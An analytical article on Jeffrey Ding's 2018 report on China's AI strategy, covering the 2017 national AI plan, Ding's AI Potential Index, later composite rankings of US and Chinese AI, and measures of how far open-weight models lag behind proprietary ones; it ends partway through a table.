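# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" and the debate over China's AI capabilities

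## The 2018 report and its reading of China's 2017 AI plan

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) examines China's strategy to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). It focuses on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Ding was then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about the future of human civilization and closed in 2024. He had earlier worked at the US State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council, according to Shephard Media's *Insight*, a defense news item about the study.

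Ding drew on his own translations of Chinese texts, figures he compiled for China and other countries, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions. The study has four parts (context, components, capabilities and consequences), and each disputes what he called a myth: that the 2017 plan began China's AI planning, that China's approach is top-down and monolithic, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that people in China hardly discuss AI ethics and safety. To dispute the claim that China is winning, he built a numerical score, the AI Potential Index, which put China at 17 and the United States at 33 out of 100. His case against the other three rests mostly on documents, so its strength depends on how accurately they reflect what officials and companies did.

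### Targets and baselines

The 2017 plan has three stages, each with targets for gross output, which is an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. The core AI industry makes general-purpose AI technology, while related industries, such as smart vehicles, apply it. Ding took this interpretation of "core" from an earlier government plan and warned that the distinction between core and related industries is not clear-cut.

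| Target year | Stated aim | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) | Growth per year needed to reach the core target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion | about 115% from 2017 |
| 2025 | World-leading in some AI fields | 400 billion | 5 trillion | about 22% from 2020 |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | about 20% from 2025 |

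Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) pointed out that the plan has no estimate of the industry's size in 2017. To judge how ambitious the plan's targets were, Ding used a figure from iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, which put the industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. Reaching the 2020 target from the 2017 figure would require tenfold growth in three years. Ding also compared the 2025 target, about USD 60 billion, with forecasts of the global AI market in that year, the highest of which was USD 126 billion.

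Nearly all the steep growth is in the first stage, so the finding of high ambition depends on iiMedia's number. Ding acknowledged in a footnote that he was assuming the firm's estimate was close to the State Council's own, and that officials might have used a different one. *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave a different figure of more than RMB 70 billion for 2017. From that base, reaching the 2020 target would require growth of about 29 percent a year, close to the pace of the later stages.

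The figures for 2019 support Ding's assumption. A vice minister of industry put the core AI industry at RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). iiMedia Research, the firm whose estimate Ding had used, gives the same number in *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告*. By then, at least, either the ministry and the firm counted the industry the same way or one took the figure from the other. Since nobody thinks the industry shrank between 2017 and 2019, the RMB 70 billion figure must have covered more than the core.

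By this narrow count, the industry had grown by more than 80 percent a year since 2017, but it would have had to triple in the remaining year to reach the plan's 2020 target.

In March 2026, the minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said China's core AI industry was worth more than RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the plan's 2025 target and already exceeds its 2030 target. Ten weeks earlier, a conference on industry and information technology had put the 2025 figure at just over RMB 1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025).

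It is unclear whether officials counted the same things in 2019 and 2025, and there is reason to doubt that they did. To rise from RMB 51 billion to RMB 1.2 trillion, the industry would have had to grow about 69 percent a year for six years. The official number of AI companies rose from 2,600 to 6,200 over the same period, so average output per company would have risen about tenfold. The boom in generative AI probably accounts for some of that, and a wider definition may account for some of the rest. In its 2020 white paper, *2020中国人工智能产业白皮书*, iiMedia Research still expected only a little over RMB 400 billion for 2025. The announcements also use the term "scale", a translation that Ding had considered less precise than "gross output". China has very likely beaten the 2025 target, but the published numbers don't reliably show by how much under the 2017 definition.

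### Who makes AI policy

Ding traced the plan's methods to 2006, when the State Council issued a 15-year plan for science and technology with an estimated RMB 500 billion in funding and sixteen "megaprojects", large state research programs in chosen fields. AI entered government planning well before July 2017. In 2016 a five-year plan for emerging industries listed AI sixth among 69 tasks. *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes an appendix that assigns ministries to each technology. Four agencies also issued a three-year AI plan in 2016, and AI became a megaproject in February 2017. The city of Tianjin announced a USD 5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released the 2017 plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion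 Lee Sedol, which two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called a "Sputnik moment".

This chronology shows that planning began before 2017. Ding also argued that China was not monolithic, pointing to rivalry inside the government. Some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers had worked on the 2006 plan, and their disagreements became public when prominent scientists criticized the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. He saw signs of similar rivalry over AI. The three-year plan of 2016 had given authority to four agencies, including the science and industry ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. When the office opened that November, 15 offices were involved in it, and in December the industry ministry issued its own AI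 plan.

The evidence for infighting over AI is weaker than the evidence for infighting in 2006. An omission from a document can reflect rivalry between agencies or just a drafting choice, and the industry ministry wrote its plan to carry out tasks from the State Council's plan. DigiChina's *Translation* describes the ministry's plan as more immediate guidance for the period to 2020, which fits an ordinary division of labor as well as competition.

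Companies provide stronger evidence. In October 2017, Alibaba announced USD 15 billion of research spending in areas including human-machine interaction and quantum computing. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) likewise found that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Ding compared this with biotechnology, an earlier state priority, where the stock market listing of the leading genomics company, BGI, raised about one three-hundredth as much as Alibaba's.

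Later research on the provinces has strengthened the evidence for Ding's reading. Local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 percent in 2007–2011 to 59 percent in 2015–2016, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh collected 580 provincial AI policy documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the provinces' AI plans with the national one. The national plan uses terms for competition 14 times and terms for national security eight times. The new AI policy documents of all the provinces together mention international competition 11 times and national security four times. Anhui's plan mentions competition with other Chinese provinces. These counts are limited evidence, since provinces have no foreign policy and little reason to write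 about one.

Khanal and colleagues added up the provincial targets for the core AI industry in 2020 and got RMB 432 billion, nearly three times the national goal, although only about half of the provinces had set any. Beijing aimed for RMB 112 billion and Shanghai for RMB 100 billion. The sum is rough, because the researchers had to estimate some values from targets for other years and Shanghai used a category of its own. Even so, it is too high for the provincial targets to have come from a central planner dividing up the national goal. The provinces also acted at different times. Jiangxi issued its plan within two months of the national one, Beijing waited until 2023, and seven provinces and regions still had none in May 2023.

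Local competition is compatible with a strong central government. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026) argues that central incentives create the competition, since local officials win promotion through visible results in the sectors that Beijing favors. A national AI fund of RMB 60 billion requires matching money from provinces. Cities outbid one another with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. This leads to considerable duplication, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The essay also holds that provinces such as Guizhou, with its cheap hydropower and many data centers, found their roles without instructions from Beijing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the essay's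 own account of a 2022 program under which the NDRC planned eight national computing hubs and routed demand from the coast to the west.

Other work from 2026 describes a similar division of labor. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to label how one policy document changes another in pairs of Chinese AI documents from 1980 to 2024. Changes of direction were more frequent in central documents, especially under Xi, while the great majority of the pairs came from the provinces. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism," in which the state builds the energy, computing and talent base on which companies and local governments compete.

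Bartley disagrees, arguing that the Communist Party now treats strategic technologies as matters of security and presses local governments and private firms to comply, which weakens the older view of the state as fragmented. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 partly supports him. It calls for coordinating where computing infrastructure is built, which a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan reads as the central government taking back authority over new capacity. Ding never denied that the central government had a guiding role, and his argument that China is not a monolith still holds, but the central government is now prepared to steer more than it was in 2018.

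### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, an informal successor to the 2017 plan. AI Plus measures success by how widely the rest of the country uses AI, rather than by what the AI industry sells, as the 2017 plan did. Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that it covers six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public services, and that the NDRC is in charge. The goals are 70 percent integration of AI in these areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to American Affairs, the document mentions neither competition nor the United States.

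Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, give some reason to expect such shifts. They describe Chinese AI policy as having moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders see the economy and China's technological position. Analysts disagree about how far the new emphasis reflects a settled view of AI. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A more cautious view, published in *American Affairs*, is that the central government has yet to choose a single path.

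Percentages of "integration" are even harder to check than gross output. A January 2026 implementation document for manufacturing sets goals for 2027 that are easier to count, such as 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects, but American Affairs advises reading even these as signals of priority, with local officials deciding the details. Jamestown Foundation's *AI Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reports that experts warn that many current uses are superficial and that underfunded local governments could slow the spread of AI.

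### Safety and military use

Ding reported mixed evidence on safety. Chinese participation in Western safety efforts was tiny. Of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, one worked at a Chinese institution. None of the 37 researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, did their funded work in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong.

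Ding found more discussion of AI ethics and safety inside China. In November 2017, the research institute of the technology company Tencent and a government research academy published a book on AI strategy that discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At a seminar to launch the book, one law scholar described AI as a trend to embrace without excessive worry, while another wanted to address the legal problems early. The 2017 plan set a 2025 target for initial AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment, but gave no specifics.

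The two findings are compatible, because attendance at a Californian conference measures contact with the West and is weak evidence of how much debate there was in Beijing. The evidence of Chinese discussion is also limited to a book, a seminar and some Chinese help in translating an engineering association's ethics guidelines. That is enough to refute the claim that there was no discussion, but it doesn't show that the discussion influenced anyone with power, a question Ding left open. He also noticed a motive besides caution, since the book presented leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to seize strategic high ground.

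He was even more tentative about the military. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) spoke of AI as revolutionary, and a general warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". But Ding judged much of the Chinese academic writing on military AI to be abstract and speculative, and said most of it referred to American research programs. He found no consensus within the PLA, and noted that the most sensitive projects are secret. The nearest applications, drone swarms and smarter missiles, could serve limited aims such as offsetting American strength in the western Pacific. He left open whether AI would transform Chinese warfare, and named the closeness of civilian and military research as the main indicator to watch.

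### State policy for the four drivers

Ding organized the rest of his policy analysis around four "drivers" of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector.

The state was trying to catch up in hardware. It built supercomputers, encouraged purchases of foreign chip companies, and financed favored domestic chipmakers through a national fund that had raised more than USD 20 billion. Foreign acquisitions were already getting harder, and in September 2017 the White House blocked a state-backed Chinese fund from buying an American chipmaker.

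China's data policy encouraged sharing within the country and restricted transfers abroad. Large technology companies agreed in 2016 to share data with the authorities, and a 2017 law required foreign firms to keep data on Chinese customers in China. Ding doubted the common belief that weak privacy rules would remain an advantage for China, because a January 2018 national standard set requirements that one American analyst considered stricter than the European Union's.

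The 2017 plan called for recruiting leading scientists from abroad and making AI an academic discipline with its own degrees and institutes. Earlier recruitment had mixed results. The Thousand Talents program selected 1,510 scientists from 6,200 applicants between 2009 and 2011, but several studies found that the best Chinese researchers overseas mostly stayed abroad.

The state gave the commercial sector both endorsement and money. The science ministry picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national platforms in self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and voice technology. Government guidance funds, which are investment funds set up by local governments and state-owned companies, had put more than USD 1 billion into domestic startups and were turning toward AI and healthcare. Their fundraising target for 2016 was RMB 3.3 trillion, while private funds actually raised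 RMB 2.2 trillion that year. However, Ding noted that none of the 911 guidance funds had yet achieved a successful exit, the sale or listing through which an investor gets its money back.

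## The AI Potential Index and later composite scores

Ding's finding that China had about half of America's AI capabilities comes from his AI Potential Index (AIPI). He chose one or more measurable proxies for each of the four drivers and expressed each country's figure as a share of the world total. He then averaged the shares within each driver and averaged the four driver scores with equal weights. The index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that one country controlled all AI technology.

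| Driver | Proxy measure | China (% of world) | US (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| | Financing of FPGA chipmakers, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| | **Average** | **5.8** | **46.2** |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | **20.0** | **5.5** |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
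| | **Average** | **16.8** | **37.3** |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |
| | **Average** | **25.9** | **41.1** |
| **AIPI** | **Average of the four drivers** | **17** | **33** |

Before rounding, China scores 17.1 and the United States 32.5, so China's score is 53 percent of America's. The other half of the world's AI capabilities is attributed to all other countries, partly because they have three-quarters of the mobile users, whether or not anyone there uses their data for AI. Because the index measures shares of inputs, Ding's word "potential" describes it better than "capabilities."

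### What the proxies count

Semiconductor production covers chips of every kind. Ding thought it relevant because established chipmakers were adapting their processors to AI and buying AI chip start-ups. His second, narrower hardware proxy concerns field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after they leave the factory, which is useful when software changes quickly. Companies used FPGAs mainly to run trained AI models. To train the models, they used graphics processing units (GPUs), which Ding called the best option. He cited a Microsoft researcher who said that one speech recognition project would have taken four years longer without GPUs.

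Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialized in GPUs, and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did, so a GPU measure would probably have lowered China's score. The drop would have been a point at most, because China's hardware score was already so low. The FPGA figures cover only two companies in each country and, as far as Ding could tell, include all the money those companies had raised since their founding.

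Ding had forecasts that China would hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 percent by 2030, but he could find no matching numbers for the United States, so he used the number of mobile users as a proxy for data. This count ignores the quality of the data and whether the organizations holding it can combine it. It also leaves out data collected abroad, which matters a great deal for American companies with users worldwide. Other omissions work against China, such as the volume of mobile payments. Ding cited a report by Kai-Fu Lee and Paul Triolo that put mobile payments by Chinese consumers at 50 times those by Americans.

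The two mobile-user shares are also inconsistent. China's 1.4 billion users at 20 percent imply a world total of 7 billion, but America's 416.7 million at 5.5 percent imply 7.6 billion. The error is harmless, since using the larger total would lower China's share only to 18.5 percent and its AIPI by less than half a point.

The count of AI experts is a bigger problem, because CSET found no commonly accepted definition of an AI expert. Ding took his figures from a study by Tencent and the data firm IT Juzi, which focused on employees of AI companies and implies a world total of about 300,000. The Canadian company Element AI searched LinkedIn profiles for people with doctorates and found 22,064, of whom 9,010 were in the United States, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI*. By that count, the United States had 41 percent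 of the experts and China had about 2 percent. The figure for China is probably too low, since LinkedIn is a poor guide to who works there.

The other research proxy is China's share of presentations at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which rose from 12.1 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2015. The source counted every co-author, so papers with more authors count for more. Ding warned that figures from 2015 might already be out of date. Neither proxy measures researchers' experience. Nearly half of AI researchers in the United States had worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter in China.

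The commercial proxies differ most from one another. China received 6.6 percent of investment in AI companies over 2012–2016, but 48 percent of start-up funding in 2017. The gap partly reflects real change, since China's share of start-up funding was only 11.3 percent in 2016, and partly reflects differences between sources. The study by IT Juzi and Tencent put China at 33 percent of the world's AI funding and the United States at 51 percent, over an unspecified period. Ding reported these figures but left them out of the index.

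Ding also wrote that a range of indicators put China's commercial AI sector at around a quarter of the size of the American one. On his own index, it scores 63 percent of the American figure (25.9 against 41.1). China had 55 percent as many AI companies as the United States and 15 percent as much investment in 2012–2016. None of these figures matches a quarter. He may have been thinking of China's 23 percent share of the world's AI companies, which is a share of the world total rather than a comparison with the United States.

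### The weighting test

Ding weighted the drivers equally because a survey of AI experts had found no consensus on which inputs matter most. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought data was important enough to put China in the best position. Ding used the index to see how much weight data would need for China to rank first.

Suppose data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the countries are level when

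20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

which gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.25. Data would then make up 64 percent of the whole index. Ding did the calculation slightly differently. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by the same factor, and got *x* = 2.29. The relative weight of data is *x* squared, which is again 5.25. He reported it cautiously as "over four times", reasoning that both changes were by a factor of more than two. The exact figure makes his case against Lu somewhat stronger than he claimed.

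The test takes the proxies as given, and a better measure of data could raise or lower the threshold. Ding also noted that data might become less important, for instance if developers trained robots in simulations.

Hardware affects the result more than data does. The United States leads by 40.4 points in hardware, 20.5 in research and 15.2 in the commercial sector, while China leads by 14.5 in data. Without hardware, China would score 20.9 and the United States 28.0, which would put China's score at about three-quarters of the American one instead of half.

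An average also lets a country make up for missing chips with extra phones. Ding recognized that the drivers depend on one another, since better chips improve algorithms and better algorithms make more use of chips, but his formula leaves this out. One way to include this dependence is to multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, which penalizes weakness in any one driver. China then scores 15 and the United States 25. The gap narrows because America's low data score reduces its result more than China's low hardware score reduces China's.

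### Swapping the proxies

Ding called the index a first-cut estimate and said its specific numbers mattered less than their relative sizes and differences. But the relative sizes also depend heavily on which proxies the index uses. Each row below shows the published index with only one change.

| Version of the index | China | US | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53 |
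| Commercial sector: only start-up funding in 2017 | 22.7 | 31.8 | 71 |
| Commercial sector: only investment in 2012–2016 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 37 |
| AI experts: Element AI's count instead of Tencent's | 15.7 | 34.4 | 46 |
| Hardware: supercomputers added as a third proxy | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61 |

The United States stays ahead in all of these versions, but "about half" could as easily have been "over a third" or "about 70 percent". The supercomputer figures are shares of the world's 500 fastest machines in June 2017, when China had 159 and the United States 168. Ding left them out because he thought their connection to AI was speculative. China would come out ahead only if hardware were measured by supercomputers alone and the commercial sector by 2017 funding alone, and then only by 29.2 to 28.6. Ding's evidence was good enough to dispute the claim that China was already winning, but too weak to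 support a particular ratio.

### Later indices

The following year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a larger comparison, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) divided 100 points among the United States, China and the European Union. They gave each metric two to five points and split most of them in proportion to the regions' figures. China had 219 of the top 500 supercomputers, for example, so it got one of the two points for that metric. Where figures were lacking, they ranked the regions instead. The United States received 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5.

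China has 73 percent of the American score in Castro and colleagues' index, compared with 53 percent in the AIPI. Most of the difference comes from adoption, a category that Ding did not include. It is worth ten points and is measured by the number of workers in firms that use or are piloting AI. China received 7.7 of those points and the United States 1.0, because China's workforce is far larger and a higher share of its firms had adopted AI (32 percent, against 22 percent in the United States). Without adoption, China would have 57 percent of the American score, close to Ding's result. Castro and colleagues also gave hardware only ten points out of 100, while Ding gave it a quarter of the index.

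Data has a quarter of the total weight in both studies, so Ding's weighting test can be repeated. The think tank's data category includes broadband subscriptions, mobile payments, health records, maps, genetic data and regulation. China leads the United States in this category by 11.6 points to 8.1, a much smaller lead than it has in mobile users. Multiplying the weight of data by about 4.4 would bring China level with the United States overall, which is not far from the 5.25 in Ding's index, because China's narrower lead in data is offset by its smaller deficit elsewhere.

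Adjusting for workforce size changes the scores more than any of these choices. When Castro and colleagues did so, the United States rose to 58.2 points and China fell to 17.5, behind the European Union's 24.3. Ding's index uses only totals, which make sense for comparing national power. Comparing how advanced two economies are calls for per-worker figures.

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) presents one of two newer indices that use a different kind of scale. It gave the United States 68.1 and China 59.4. For each indicator, Li and Yin set a low and a high anchor value, based on international benchmarks or policy goals, and scored each country by where it fell between them. They weighted seven dimensions, from 20 percent each for research and industry down to 10 percent each for policy, social impact and the use of AI in science.

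This method can make very large differences look small. Li and Yin cite a finding that US private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's in 2024. Under the think tank's proportional method, the United States would get over 90 percent of the points the two countries share for that indicator. In Li and Yin's index, the score for the whole industry dimension is 14.8 to 11.2. Another two-fifths of the overall gap comes from policy and governance, where they credit the United States with a more mature framework, partly because of its growing number of federal and state actions on AI legislation. Ding's index includes no comparable judgment about institutions. Li and Yin acknowledge that their index does not fully capture the 2024 surge in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots.

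Peking University and the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produce the Global AI Innovation Index. The edition released in July 2025, which covers 2024, gave the United States 77.97 and China 58.01, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. CGTN's *Different AI action plans* (2025) also covered that edition. The next edition, which covers 2025, gave the United States 78.44 and China 60.49, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. That edition scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five areas, including infrastructure, research, industry and international cooperation.

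The *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a very different picture. It compares 36 countries using default weights that users can change, and it scores the United States at 78.6 and China at 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*.

| Index | What a score means | US | China | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
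| Ding, 2018 | Share of the world's AI inputs | 33 | 17 | 53 |
| Castro and colleagues, 2019 | Share of points split among three regions | 44.2 | 32.3 | 73 |
| Global AI Innovation Index, 2025 edition | Composite score across five areas | 77.97 | 58.01 | 74 |
| Li and Yin, 2025 | Position between fixed anchors | 68.1 | 59.4 | 87 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Composite score with adjustable weights | 78.6 | 36.95 | 47 |
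| Global AI Innovation Index, 2026 edition | Composite score across five areas | 78.44 | 60.49 | 77 |

### Why the scores do not form a trend

China's apparent progress in this table depends on which indices are compared. Some rows suggest that China rose from half of the American level in 2018 to nearly nine-tenths in 2025, but using Stanford's index as the endpoint suggests a slight fall. The American scores in the Stanford and Chinese indices are almost identical, while China's scores differ by more than 20 points. China cannot have been at both levels, so the difference must come from the choice of indicators, weights and scaling.

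A score expressed as a percentage of the American score is especially unreliable on an anchored scale, because the percentage depends on where zero lies. Suppose one country has 40 units of something and another has 80. If the anchors are 0 and 100, they score 40 and 80, so the first country's score is half the second's. If the low anchor is 20 instead, they score 25 and 75, so the first country's score is only a third of the second's.

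Ding's scores and those of Castro and colleagues are both based on shares, which allows a rough comparison. China has 34 percent of the combined US and Chinese total in the AIPI and 42 percent in the think tank's index. The difference isn't evidence of Chinese progress between 2018 and 2019, because the second index counts adoption and gives hardware less weight.

Successive editions of one index are a better guide, provided the method stays the same. The Stanford tool does not meet that condition because its 2025 edition cut its scoring indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India. The Center for Data Innovation kept its method nearly unchanged in its 2021 update, but had new data for only about half of the metrics. Castro and McLaughlin (2021) found in that update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, that China had gained on the United States, or extended a lead over it, in more than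 half of the metrics with new data. Yet the overall American lead grew slightly, to 44.6 against 32.0, because the index gives heavy weight to venture capital and private equity funding. Chinese AI firms had raised 80 percent as much as American ones in 2017 and 2018, but only about 40 percent as much in 2019. The same kind of volatile measure can move Ding's ratio from 37 to 71 percent.

The Global AI Innovation Index has the longest recent series, and it shows the American lead over China shrinking from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. Liu reports that China gained more than ten points on the United States in several indicators, including the number of influential machine learning models and activity in open-source AI projects. China still trails in highly cited papers at the top AI conferences and in computing power for AI, and it has fallen further behind in venture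 capital.

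## Reception of the report and direct measures of the gap

Press coverage of Ding's report in 2018 focused on the ratio between the two countries' scores. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated an index of each country's share of AI inputs as a measure of how good its AI was. The article did mention that the United States led in everything except data, and that China's data was narrow because it all came from within the country. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about Chinese advances was overblown. His research center lists MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post among the outlets that covered the report.

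A 2019 survey of American public opinion, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, cited Ding's finding that China had about half of America's AI capabilities. The researchers suspected that media stories about China catching up had shaped Americans' views, and suggested studying whether accurate information would change those views. Since the survey came from Ding's own center, the citation is little evidence of wider influence. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) thanked Ding and several others for translating Chinese government and corporate documents on AI, which is better evidence of outside influence, though for Ding's translations rather than his index.

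Ding himself made some of the most specific criticisms of the report. In the interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he recalled that people at his center had debated whether to release the index at all. He also said that the number of mobile users, his proxy for data, had no meaningful bearing on which country would have a head start in self-driving cars. In the podcast interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), he said he had probably overemphasized government policy. If he rewrote the report, he would pay more attention to local governments and to firms such as iFlytek, which was setting up research institutes with a university. This criticism follows from his argument that China is not monolithic, because State Council documents are a poor guide to what cities and companies are doing.

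### Rival readings of 2018 and 2019

The best-known case for Chinese strength was *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing who had run Google's business in China. Lee argued that the main scientific breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened and that the remaining work was to apply it. He expected this to favor countries with plenty of data, aggressive entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a supportive government, and to make elite researchers less important.

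If Lee was right, data and the commercial sector deserved more weight than Ding gave them. But on Ding's figures, adding equal weight to both would never put China first, because America's lead in the commercial sector (15.2 points) was slightly larger than China's lead in data (14.5 points). Lee could reply that counts of companies and investment don't measure what he valued in Chinese entrepreneurs, such as their speed and their willingness to copy and adapt.

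Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made a similar case in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest. He thought China was laying the groundwork for a "generational advantage" in AI. He wrote that by 2018 China was filing 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States and graduating three times as many computer scientists. Chinese start-ups had also received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, while American ones had received 40 percent. Those shares are close to the start-up funding figures in Ding's index, but Ding averaged his figures with measures on which China did badly.

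He also objected that many popular counts measured quantity alone. He told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers outside China cited American patents and papers more often than Chinese ones, and that some of China's supposed AI specialists might have only an associate degree or a technical certificate. Vanian also compared China's database of more than a billion facial images, which people often named as an advantage, with the FBI's database of more than 640 million.

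Ding thought exaggeration affected policy. He told the Future of Life Institute about a leaked US National Security Council memo that cited China's supposed lead in AI as one justification for centralizing American telecommunications in preparation for 5G. The memo did not explain how the two were connected.

### The 2019 testimony

On June 7, 2019, Ding testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that much of the research showing China about to overtake the United States suffered from an "AI abstraction problem". He meant, according to Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019), that people use "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, which makes the concept too vague for analysis.

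Ding later gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a defense news article that had called China the world leader in generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks compete so that one learns to produce realistic images. He asked whether leading meant training the people who would improve the technique, using it in the military, or publishing the most papers about it. A country could lead in one of these and trail in the others.

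The same objection applies to the AI Potential Index. In his written testimony, Ding replaced its single score with three separate comparisons.

| Comparison | Main measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific inputs and outputs | Citations per AI paper, relative to the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Layers of the AI industry | Share of open-source AI software developed mainly in the country | 13% | 66% |
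| Subfields | Facial-recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | Fewer than 150 |

The citation figures imply that the average American paper received more than twice as many citations as the average Chinese one (1.83 / 0.85 = 2.15). But an average is a poor measure of a country's best work, because a country with a few excellent laboratories and many mediocre ones would score badly.

For the second comparison, Ding divided the industry into foundations, technologies and applications. Open-source software belongs to the foundations, because developers everywhere build on it. He thought such software gave American companies a further advantage. Chinese programmers who learned Google's tools, for instance, became potential recruits for Google.

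The third comparison was the most favorable to China, but it counted patents without measuring their quality, a weakness Ding had criticized elsewhere. He also expected Chinese companies to have an advantage in processing the Chinese language, but thought Google's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were far ahead in self-driving cars. In military AI, the United States had filed more than seven times as many patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract. Those figures cover 2003 to 2015, so they can't reflect any effect of the 2017 plan.

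Ding concluded, as he had in 2018, that China was not poised to overtake the United States. This time he could identify where the United States was ahead, but he had no way to combine the three comparisons into an overall gap.

### Models

More direct comparisons have since become possible because developers everywhere can run the same tests on general-purpose AI models. Analysts often measure how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the best proprietary models. They take an open-weight model's score and find when a proprietary model first reached it. This lag is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest proprietary ones are American.

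Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag depends heavily on the test. On a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Across 18 benchmarks, however, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout.

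The line turned out to be too optimistic. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, was further behind, at 177 days.

Other measures give similar results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap between open and closed models of eight points on this index, equivalent to about four months. On September 1, 2026, the gap was five points.

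| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
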